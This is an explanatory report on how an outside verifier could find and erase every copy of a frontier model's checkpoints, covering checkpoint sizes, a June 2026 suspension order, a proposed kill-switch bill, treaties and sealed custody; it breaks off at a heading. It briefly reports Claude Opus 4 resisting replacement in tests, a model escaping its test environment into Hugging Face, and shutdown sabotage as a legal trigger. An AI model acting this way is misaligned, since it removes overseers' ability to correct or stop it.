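# Finding and Verifiably Destroying Every Copy of a Frontier Model's Training Checkpoints

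## What a training checkpoint contains

A training checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model that a developer can use to run the model or continue training it. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) produces many checkpoints, and a complete copy of any late one is, for practical purposes, the model itself. A court or regulator that wanted to permanently eliminate such a model would have to deal with the checkpoints, because closing the public service leaves them intact and the developer could reopen it the next day. Whether an outsider could be sure that no copy remains depends first on what the files contain, how big they are and why there are so many.

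### What training changes

A large language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and gives a probability for each fragment of text, or token, that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. Engineers normally fix the network's layout before training. The weights start as random values and change during training, and nearly everything the finished model can do is encoded in them.

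Training changes the model's weights in small steps. In each step, as Lockwood (2025) describes in *LLM training without a parallel file system*, the graphics processors (GPUs) load a batch of text, run it through the network, adjust the weights, and then synchronise so that every working copy of the model has the same weights. To adjust the weights, the software computes a gradient for each one, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error.

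A gradient from one batch is noisy, so developers smooth it. Adam, for years the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights), keeps two running statistics for every weight *w*. With *g* for the newest gradient, and leaving out a correction that matters only early on, each step does this:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, an average of recent gradients, or momentum
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², an average of their squares, or variance
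- w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε), the change to the weight itself

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1, η sets the size of the step, and ε prevents division by zero. A weight moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign and barely moves if they keep changing sign. The values m and v make up the optimizer state. The model still runs without them, but anyone resuming its training has to rebuild the averages from scratch, and the run may be unsteady for a while.

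All of this sits in the machines' working memory, and a crash erases it. Crashes are routine at this scale. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100, a common training GPU, fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 has a failure about every three hours, and a cluster of a million has one about every three minutes. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one failure can stop the whole run.

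Saving the training state at intervals limits how much work a failure destroys. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average GPU time lost per failure as n/2 × G × t, where n is the number of steps between saves, G the number of GPUs and t the time per step. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at ByteDance, describes a large text model that took about 8.3 seconds per step and was saved every 200 steps, or roughly every 28 minutes. At that rate, a failure on 10,000 GPUs would waste about 2,300 GPU-hours on average. Saving twice as often would halve the loss, so developers have a reason to save more checkpoints.

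### The parts of a full checkpoint

A full checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data, and metadata. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's checkpointing software, which saves the weights, a more precise copy of them, and the Adam optimizer's two statistics from GPU memory. From the machines' ordinary memory, it saves the position in the data, any text loaded but not yet used, the state of the random-number generator, the step count, and the schedule for the step size. The metadata records what each block of numbers is and where it belongs in the model.

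The weights are the part of a checkpoint that a destruction order has to cover. Erasing the metadata makes a checkpoint awkward to reassemble but removes none of the weights. The data position and step count matter only to a developer who wants to resume training exactly where it stopped.

A checkpoint's contents rarely sit in one file. A frontier model is too big for a single GPU, so the training software splits it into slices. In the arrangement that Wang and colleagues describe, several GPUs hold identical copies of each slice and process different text, and one GPU from each such group writes the slice to its own file, called a shard. In the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), every process writes its shard in parallel, so the checkpoint on disk is a folder of many files.

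A single shard will not run by itself, so erasing a few shards disables a copy until someone replaces them from another copy of the same checkpoint. The size of the checkpoint does not depend on the size of the cluster. Lockwood points out that the replicas are identical after each step and only one needs saving, so a model trained on 16,000 machines leaves a checkpoint as large as the same model trained on three.

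### How large a checkpoint is

Training commonly does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each and are quick to process. Many of the changes to a weight are too small to survive rounding to 16 bits, so the software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and applies the changes to that copy. The Adam optimizer's statistics are also 32-bit numbers.

| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
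|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's momentum | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's variance | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full checkpoint, all of the above | 14 | 14 TB |
| Inference copy at 4 bits per weight | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |

Wang and colleagues also use 14 bytes per parameter. Another common figure is 16, which goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory. *ZeRO* adds two bytes for the gradients, as does *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Sixteen bytes is correct for memory during training, but a checkpoint can leave out the gradients because the next batch produces new ones. Lockwood, in *storage for llm training*, still uses 16 bytes as a rule of thumb for checkpoints.

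Developers seldom publish a full checkpoint, but BigScience posted one for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *bloom-optimizer-states*. At fourteen bytes per parameter, it should take up 2.46 TB. The posted files total 2.51 TB, about two per cent more. BigScience reports in its notes that the 16-bit weights make up about a seventh of the whole, which is consistent with two bytes out of fourteen.

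The total varies with the training recipe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at about 840 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. It counts the precise copy and Adam's statistics but leaves out the working weights, which can be recovered by rounding the precise copy. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives the same total for a model of that size (782 GB in the binary units it uses), but its version includes the gradients and has no precise copy.

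A checkpoint's size also depends on the optimizer. Adam keeps two statistics per weight, while the newer Muon optimizer keeps a single momentum value, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained the trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025) with a variant of Muon, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports using Muon for the large weight matrices and a form of Adam for the rest. With Muon, the 14 TB in the table would fall to roughly 10 TB. An inspector who finds a 10 TB folder therefore needs to know how the model was trained before using the folder's size to judge which model it holds or whether it is complete.

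Inference copies, which hold only the weights in a form ready to run, are far smaller than training checkpoints. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits each. At 4 bits per parameter it would take up 1.4 TB, but the release is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Willison lists Kimi K2 Thinking, a 4-bit model with about one trillion parameters, at 594 GB. The original Kimi K2, with the same number of parameters, was 1.03 TB. The 4-bit releases are larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply because such formats also store scaling factors and usually leave some parts of the model at higher precision.

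A trillion-parameter model can thus take up 14 TB as a full checkpoint or 0.5 TB as a 4-bit copy. Lockwood notes that one standard eight-GPU training machine comes with 30 TB of local drives. That is enough for two full checkpoints or sixty 4-bit copies. A search for only very large files would find the full checkpoints needed for further training but could easily miss the 4-bit copies, which are enough to run the model.

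### Why developers make so many copies

Developers use checkpoints to recover from failures, to test a model during training, and to release it, and each use creates more files.

Most checkpoint data is saved so that training can recover from failures. NVIDIA describes saving every 30 minutes as standard practice. That produces 48 checkpoints a day, or 1.13 petabytes (1,130 TB) a month for its example of a 70-billion-parameter model. For a trillion-parameter model, at 14 TB per checkpoint, the monthly total would be about 20 petabytes. Developers don't need to keep it all, but they need more than the latest checkpoint, because a bug may damage the model long before anyone notices, and the only remedy then is to go back to an earlier state. Wan and colleagues therefore call it necessary to store checkpoints from different points in the run. A single checkpoint can also pass through several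 places, from one machine's memory to a neighbouring machine's drive and then to shared storage.

Testing spreads copies to more places. Chen and colleagues report that ByteDance typically evaluates a model every thousand training steps, on separate clusters that are often in another data centre, since older chips are good enough for the job. The evaluation cluster fetches the shards that hold weights, merges them, drops the optimizer state, and writes the result to its own storage in a standard inference format. Before the tests begin, it rearranges that copy to suit the GPUs it will run on and writes it out again. A routine check of an unfinished model therefore often puts a ready-to-run version of it at a second site. Over 30 days and 19 training runs, ByteDance carried out 3,589 such evaluations, which caught 156 serious regressions. Because the evaluations are so useful, no developer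 will give them up to make a later search for copies easier.

Checkpoints are loaded far more often for other purposes than to recover from failures, which may be the best-known reason for saving them. Wan and colleagues found that over six months, jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of GPUs 1,870 times to resume an interrupted run, 13,080 times to move a model from one stage of training to the next, and 19,844 times for evaluation. These figures count rearrangements, not stored files, but under the company's older practice each rearrangement was a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint and uploaded a new version beside the old one. ByteCheckpoint avoids the extra file by rearranging the data as it loads.

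A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private still has to copy them onto every server that answers requests, and a popular service needs a great many. If the developer publishes the weights, there are soon too many copies to count. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that anyone may download Kimi K3, modify it and run it locally. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Another user's copy on Hugging Face contains the weights in 96 numbered shards, most about 17 GB, and the configuration files needed to run them. If Moonshot erased every drive it owns, copies of K3 would remain elsewhere. An order to destroy every copy makes sense only if the developer has kept the weights private and nobody has stolen them.

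### Finding, erasing and showing

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from cryptography. The prover is the party that must show it has complied, normally the developer. The verifier is the outside party that checks, such as a regulator, a court-appointed expert or an inspector from another country. The prover runs the machines and has the records. It may have a strong motive to hold something back, because frontier models cost so much to train. The verifier starts with what the prover discloses and what it can discover for itself.

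Destroying every copy of a checkpoint involves three tasks: finding all the copies, erasing each one so that nobody can recover it, and showing the verifier that both are done. An honest developer can miss copies because so much of the copying is automatic, and an evaluation cluster in another city may still hold a merged file that no one remembers. Erasing the copies is mostly an engineering problem, although deleting a file often leaves its data on the drive. The hardest thing to show the verifier is that every copy was found. A verifier can check that a drive it is given is empty, but this isn't evidence about drives nobody has mentioned, and a half-terabyte copy can fit on one of those.

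## Suspending a model and terminating it

Suspending a model means stopping it but keeping its files intact, so that the developer can run it again. Terminating it means leaving no usable copy anywhere, so that the only way to get it back is to train it again. An outsider may not be able to tell which has happened, because a user's request would return the same error message whether the developer had changed one setting or wiped every drive it owned.

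Four different states could lie behind that message.

| State | What has changed | What the developer still has | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access cut off | Outside users cannot reach the model | Everything, including the ability to run it internally | Reopen the service |
| Running stopped | No machine runs the model, inside the company or outside | All the files | Load the weights onto GPUs again |
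| Files erased | No usable copy exists | Training data, code and experienced staff | Train the model again |
| Rebuilding prevented | Controls stop anyone from training an equivalent | Whatever the controls leave it | Wait for the controls to lapse, or evade them |

Cutting off access to a model and stopping it from running both suspend it. Terminating it requires erasing its files. Preventing anyone from rebuilding the model is a different task, because it has to continue for as long as the ban is meant to last. A government can also try to prevent rebuilding without erasing anything, by restricting new training while existing models stay in use.

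Anyone with an account can check that access to the model has ended. A verifier needs to see into the company's data centres to check that the model isn't running internally, and needs to know about every copy to check that the model has been erased.

### What erasure leaves behind

A developer that has erased every checkpoint of a model still has the training data, the code and the people who built it. Building it a second time would also take less work, because much of the work on a frontier model goes into failed experiments that the developer would not need to repeat.

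A second attempt mainly requires computing time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would repeat the run in about nine days. Repeating a run with a hundred times as much arithmetic would take 100,000 of them about three months. A company that already owns the chips would mostly lose the other work they could have done in that time.

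Replacing an erased model also takes less computing as time passes. Scher and colleagues note that the capability developers get from a given amount of computing rises rapidly as algorithms and data improve. If the computing needed for some level of ability halved every year, a developer could match an erased model three years later with an eighth of the original computing. Erasure therefore delays the developer, but the delay from retraining is shorter the longer the developer waits to start.

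A model retrained with the same recipe would not have exactly the same weights as the original, because the new run would start from different random weights, and small differences in the order of the data or the arithmetic grow over a long run. Whether this matters depends on why somebody wanted the model destroyed. Retraining will very probably bring back a dangerous general ability, such as finding flaws in software. Erasure might permanently remove a danger peculiar to one run, such as a hidden tendency to deceive its operators, though nobody could be sure of that before testing the replacement.

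Stopping a determined developer from rebuilding would require controlling chips, research and people. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligent AI would let an international agency interview researchers who had worked in banned areas and monitor their employment and whereabouts. This power is drastic, but the number of people who matter most may be small. The commentary on the article cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model.

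### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced one of the most capable models then available off the market for nearly three weeks. The American company Anthropic had released it on 9 June under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

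On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. The quoted wording comes from *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5.

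Legally, this was an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel because the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. A customer with staff in Canada soon sued to have the order set aside. Even on the government's broad reading, the powers it cited concern who may receive a technology. The reported text did not require Anthropic to stop running the model, let alone erase it, and an American employee could apparently have kept using it.

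Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everybody, which was more than the letter required. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. That evening, Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply shortly before 9:59 pm, then an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

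His log is good evidence that his access ended, and about as much as any outsider could collect. It doesn't show whether Anthropic was still running the model internally, which it probably was. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested both the old and the new safeguards. All this work would probably have required running Fable 5.

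Officials never described the stop as permanent. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). For a few days, the same underlying model was available as Mythos 5 while still suspended under its other name.

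Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's account mentions the new classifier but no change to the model. By the definitions above, the episode was a suspension of the mildest kind.

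The suspension was also incomplete. Earlier in the year Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access to an older version, Mythos Preview, and some of them kept that access. The industrial security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco both confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join the programme but learned that it would get no access.

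It is unclear whether the order covered Mythos Preview, and the government has not published the letter. The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" has no version number and could easily include the Preview. But Anthropic said the order applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not affect its other models, and Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* also concludes that earlier versions probably fell outside it. The treatment of ENISA fits either reading, since Anthropic may have been cautious about any foreign customer. The Preview was probably not covered, although it was closely related to the suspended model and had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It stayed in use because an order about a "model" could be read narrowly. An order to erase a model could be read just as narrowly, and there would be less chance of correcting a mistake later.

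### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The June order led Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to propose a law made for the purpose. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law". They also pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

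Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to answer requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the model down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a loss of control.

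The bill doesn't define "shut down". The term could mean something more than stopping inference and ending access, since the bill lists it separately from those steps, but it can't mean erasure. After any emergency order, the developer must "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (telemetry is the records a system generates as it operates). The list of steps the Secretary may order is open-ended, but an order to erase the weights would contradict this duty. A developer that wiped its drives in response to an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The Act would therefore let the Secretary suspend a model, but it would come close to banning the termination of any model under such an order.

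The duty to preserve has no end date. The bill also does not specify how many copies the developer should keep, how well it must guard them, or whether it may continue studying the model.

The bill is stronger on checking compliance. The developer must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department must then verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Compulsory verification is unusual and welcome. But the word "or" lets the department choose its method, and if it used telemetry alone, it would be relying on records from the developer's own machines. The inspectors' task is also fairly modest. They would need to establish that the company had stopped offering or running a model, and they could expect to find its files in place.

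Under the bill, one kind of loss of control is a model gaining access to its own weights without permission. In that case, a copy might end up somewhere the developer doesn't know about. The four listed steps all concern the model as the developer operates it, and none mentions tracing or destroying stray copies.

The bill's coverage also has gaps. It applies to systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would also not cover a model in its first year on sale, as Fable 5 was in June. The Secretary could, however, revise the definitions by rule.

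The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the bill's introduction as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, but it has not become law. Lieu, newly chosen as chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed in the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

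### Draft treaties and erasure

The treaties that campaigners have drafted are far more ambitious than the Kill Switch Act, but the most detailed of them does not require the destruction of dangerous models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require every large group of AI chips to be kept at monitored sites. An international agency could pause a permitted run and demand its checkpoints, including the finished model. A country that discovered a run over the limit would have to halt it, and the run could resume only with the agency's approval, which makes sense only if somebody has kept the checkpoint.

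Existing models would survive, and their owners could train them further as long as no run exceeded 10²³ operations. The draft provides for the supervised and certified destruction of computer chips that go out of use, but not of models. Scher and colleagues also aim to keep current AI applications available while restricting new training. Their proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Other proposals also focus on development. *New AI safety treaty paper out* would authorize a network of national AI safety institutes to pause it, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban it above a fixed amount of computing.

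AI chips are easier to track than model files because they are expensive, physical and made by few companies, while a file can be copied in minutes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its agreement acknowledges that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. An agency that can count chips may be able to prevent a new model from being trained, even if it has no hope of finding every copy of an existing one.

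Controlling chips does not remove the need to erase files. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows groups of chips with less capacity than 16 H100s to stay outside monitored sites. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to hold a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model. A hidden copy could therefore run on unmonitored hardware, though only for a few users.

The main examples of compulsory model deletion in domestic law come from consumer protection, where the US regulator has made companies delete models built on data they had no right to use. A government that wanted to terminate a frontier model because it was dangerous would find little to copy in these proposals.

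### Reasons to keep the weights

The best argument against erasure is that the order might be a mistake. The June order went out without a review by other government departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no such review was required. Anthropic later tested for the alleged danger in its older and smaller models and in two of OpenAI's, and every model it tried could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did lift the controls within three weeks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers had suspected from the start that the aim was to punish the company for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. If Lutnick had ordered erasure and Anthropic had complied that night,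 a later finding that the order was mistaken would have made little difference.

An order to erase a model also weakens any right of appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary would have five days to decide, and the developer could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. That is tolerable for a suspension, but a developer that had already erased its model could win its appeal and still not get the model back.

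Weights are also evidence. Lieu and Moran want developers to preserve forensic records so that people learn from failures. The logs of the OpenAI incident can show what the model did on one occasion, but investigators have to run the model to learn how often it would do the same again, or whether a proposed fix works. Courts may need the weights too. Parties to American lawsuits must keep relevant evidence, and a model's weights could easily be relevant in a case about what it had memorised. Copyhype (2026) reported in July that newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had asked the court to punish the company for, among other things, allegedly deleting evidence. A developer ordered to erase weights that it also had a duty to keep would need a court to decide which obligation took priority.

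Some developers want to keep their old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released and every model it used significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including that researchers can learn from past models and that some users are attached to them. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

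Anthropic's other reason is safety. In test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes resorted to harmful means when the testers left it no acceptable ones. Anthropic hopes that keeping the weights will make retirement less likely to provoke such behaviour. If that is right, erasing models could make the most dangerous ones harder to shut down. However, the scenarios were fictional, and nobody has shown that promising to preserve weights changes a model's behaviour.

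The commitment covers weights but does not mention optimizer states or the thousands of intermediate checkpoints. It is also voluntary, so a lawful order to erase would presumably override it. A retired model can also remain in use. Anthropic first applied the commitment to Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its website, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

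### Reasons to destroy them

Every argument for keeping the weights assumes that the holder can protect them from theft. A thief needs to succeed only once, and an inference copy is enough. Stored weights also stay dangerous for a long time, because plenty of old systems never get repaired and the hardware needed to run the model gets cheaper every year. This is true even though newer models will overtake a stolen one and defenders will repair many of the flaws it could find. A company that promises to keep the weights for as long as it exists must therefore guard them for that whole time.

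A suspended model also earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to want it back. When Commerce shut down Fable 5, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove describes the risk of further shutdowns by the government as a threat to that sale. The government has its own reasons to give way, including its wish to keep American AI ahead of China's. The June episode doesn't prove that pressure decides such cases, because the order may well have deserved to be reversed. But it shows how quickly a suspension can be reversed, since the model was back on sale worldwide within 19 days. A government facing a real danger would have had the same incentives to reverse the order and could have done so just as easily.

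Another worry is who will control the weights later, since companies can be sold, fail or come under new management, and governments change too. Anthropic's commitment lasts at least as long as the company does, but the announcement has no plan for the weights after that. Even people who completely trust the current custodian might not want a model that can help build weapons to be sold in a bankruptcy.

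Erasure achieves less than it seems to, because the developer can train again. If competitors will match a model's abilities in six months, destroying its weights delays those abilities by six months at most. The case for erasure is much stronger if the model is well ahead of its rivals, or if some other control is holding back new training. Under a treaty that capped training runs, the models from before the cap would be the most capable in existence, and nobody could lawfully train a replacement. Stealing one would be worth far more than it is today, so the lack of an erasure clause in the draft treaties looks like a real omission.

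Much of the disagreement is about how long to keep the weights. Appeals, investigations and lawsuits require them for months or perhaps a few years, but the risk of theft or misuse lasts as long as the files exist. It is therefore probably sensible to preserve a dangerous model at first and erase it by a fixed date, unless a court extends the period. The Kill Switch Act provides for preservation but sets no date for erasure.

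### Sealed custody by a third party

While a model is suspended, somebody has to hold its weights, but not necessarily the developer. The developer could give one copy to an independent custodian and erase the rest, so that it could not restart the model on its own. No law or treaty described here sets this up, although the If Anyone Builds It draft comes close by letting its agency collect checkpoints and test models at the agency's own facilities.

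The custodian shouldn't be able to run the model alone either, and encryption can prevent this. The developer and the verifier encrypt the weights and divide the key into, say, five shares, held by different institutions, so that any three can rebuild it. In this method, called secret sharing, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so three holders can work out the key. Parabolas through any two of the points can cross the axis at any height, so two holders who conspire learn nothing about the key.

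This deals well with some of the dangers. A thief would need both the encrypted file and three shares. A company that wanted to reopen its service would have to persuade three institutions, some of which could be abroad or under a court's supervision. If the authorities later chose termination, they could have any three of the five holders destroy their shares, which would make the file unreadable even if the custodian refused to give it up.

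Sealing the model this way handles other problems badly. The holders might have copied their shares. Whoever encrypts the weights sees them unencrypted and may also see the key, so the encryption has to happen on a machine that the verifier controls. The developer might hand over the wrong file, so the verifier would have to run the model and compare its answers with those of the public service before sealing it. Researchers can't study a sealed model, and each time the holders open it, someone has another chance to copy it. If the holders answer to one government, pressure on that government is enough to get the model released.

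Sealed custody is still a suspension, since three institutions can undo it, and an authority that ordered it would be wrong to announce that the model no longer existed. It is a better suspension than the one in the Kill Switch Act, which leaves the files with the company that most wants the model back. But it works only if the developer has erased every other copy, since a developer that secretly kept one would still have the model.

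## Which files count as copies

Erasing every copy of a model requires first deciding which files count as copies. A developer's storage will hold files that differ from the released model only by a little rounding, versions with an extra week of training, and checkpoints saved halfway through the original run. If an order covers only "the model", the developer gets to choose which of these files to erase.

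Legislators have begun to define a model, though for purposes other than destruction. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft in the US Congress that deals partly with audits of frontier developers, describes a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Read literally, this means that changing one weight produces a different model, so a developer could erase the original and keep the altered version. But the draft also adds the computing used for later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) to the original's total, as if the fine-tuned version were still the same model. A destruction order must specify whether altered versions count as the same model.

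### A test for a copy

A file counts as a copy if its holder could use it to restore most of the model's abilities at a small fraction of the original training cost.

An order would need numbers for "most" and "small". It might set them at 90 per cent of the model's score on named tests and 10 per cent of the original computing. For a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, 10 per cent is about a day's work for 10,000 H100s. A limit of 1 per cent would be more lenient, because the developer could then keep files that it could turn back into the model in a day. The named tests should also measure the abilities that prompted the order. If a government wants a model destroyed because it finds flaws in software, a version that still finds them should count as a copy even if it can no longer use French.

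To count as a copy, a file must also come from the model's weights, through copying, conversion, compression, merging or further training. Without this condition, the test would include a competitor's equally good model, which would give its holder the same abilities at no training cost but which nobody would call a copy.

| File | What restoring the model would take | Is it a copy? |
|---|---|---|
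| Bit-identical replica | Loading it | Yes |
| Single shard | All or nearly all of the other shards | As part of a set |
| Resharded or reformatted version | Loading it, perhaps after conversion | Yes |
| Version compressed to 4 bits | Loading it and accepting a small loss of quality | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version | Usually nothing more | Usually |
| Adapter file | The base model that it modifies | Not by itself |
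| Merge of several models | Depends on the model's share of the merge | Often |
| Earlier checkpoint | The rest of the training run | If it is late enough |
| Saved outputs | Training another model on them | No |
| Student trained on the outputs | Nothing, if the student is good enough | No, though it may be as dangerous |

### The harder cases

The order should cover single shards, even though none runs alone, because a holder who keeps each shard in a different place still has a copy. A set with a shard missing may count too, because developers sometimes shrink a model by cutting parts out and then repair the damage with more training. Meta made two small Llama 3.2 models this way from the larger Llama 3.1. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports detecting that relationship in the weights.

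In practice, a version of a model compressed to 4 bits is easy to classify as a copy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in that form, which it would be unlikely to do if the compression destroyed most of the model's abilities. A model may lose somewhat more if its developer didn't train it with that format in mind.

Fine-tuning can change a model even less than compression does. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that sorts model files into categories such as exact copy, compressed copy, fine-tune and merge. The tool misclassified one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a change of number format because the weights were so close to the original's. But heavy fine-tuning can erode the original model's abilities, so a verifier may have to run the file to find out which ones remain.

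An adapter is a small file of changes to apply to a model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) lists adapters and the related method LoRA (low-rank adaptation) among the alternatives that take less compute than retraining all the weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, and B and A are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 67 million in W. An adapter is useless once its base model is gone. But if the dangerous model is itself an adapter on top of a base that anyone can download, the adapter restores the whole danger with almost no effort, and the order has to cover it. Whether a file passes the test therefore depends on what else will still be available.

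A merge combines the weights of several models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base. If someone mixes 60 per cent of model A with 40 per cent of model B, each merged weight is W = 0.6A + 0.4B. Anyone who has the merge, model B and the recipe can calculate A = (W − 0.4B) / 0.6. Rounding errors grow as A's share shrinks, and the subtraction fails for merging methods that randomly discard part of each model's changes. But A can still be recovered from a simple merge that contains a large share of it, even if the merge performs badly. A verifier who has samples of all the parent models can estimate their shares. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for a merge of three models and came within 0.011 of the published proportions.

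A run of 100,000 steps with a save every 200, as in the ByteDance example, would leave 500 checkpoints if the developer kept them all. Under a 10 per cent limit, the 50 from the last tenth of the run would all count as copies. Some earlier ones might count too, because models tend to improve more slowly late in a run and may already have most of their abilities by then. A checkpoint from before the final stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve long problems, is harder to judge because the cost of those stages varies a lot.

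Saved outputs are only text and can't be run, but someone can use them to train a second model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). This method is called distillation. How much the student learns depends on how many outputs there are and how good it was to begin with. A good student could have most of the teacher's abilities and cost far less to train, but none of its weights come from the teacher, so it is not a derived copy. Calling it one would extend the term to any model whose training data included the teacher's published answers. If an order is meant to remove an ability from the world, it should cover students in a separate clause.

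### Hashes identify exact copies

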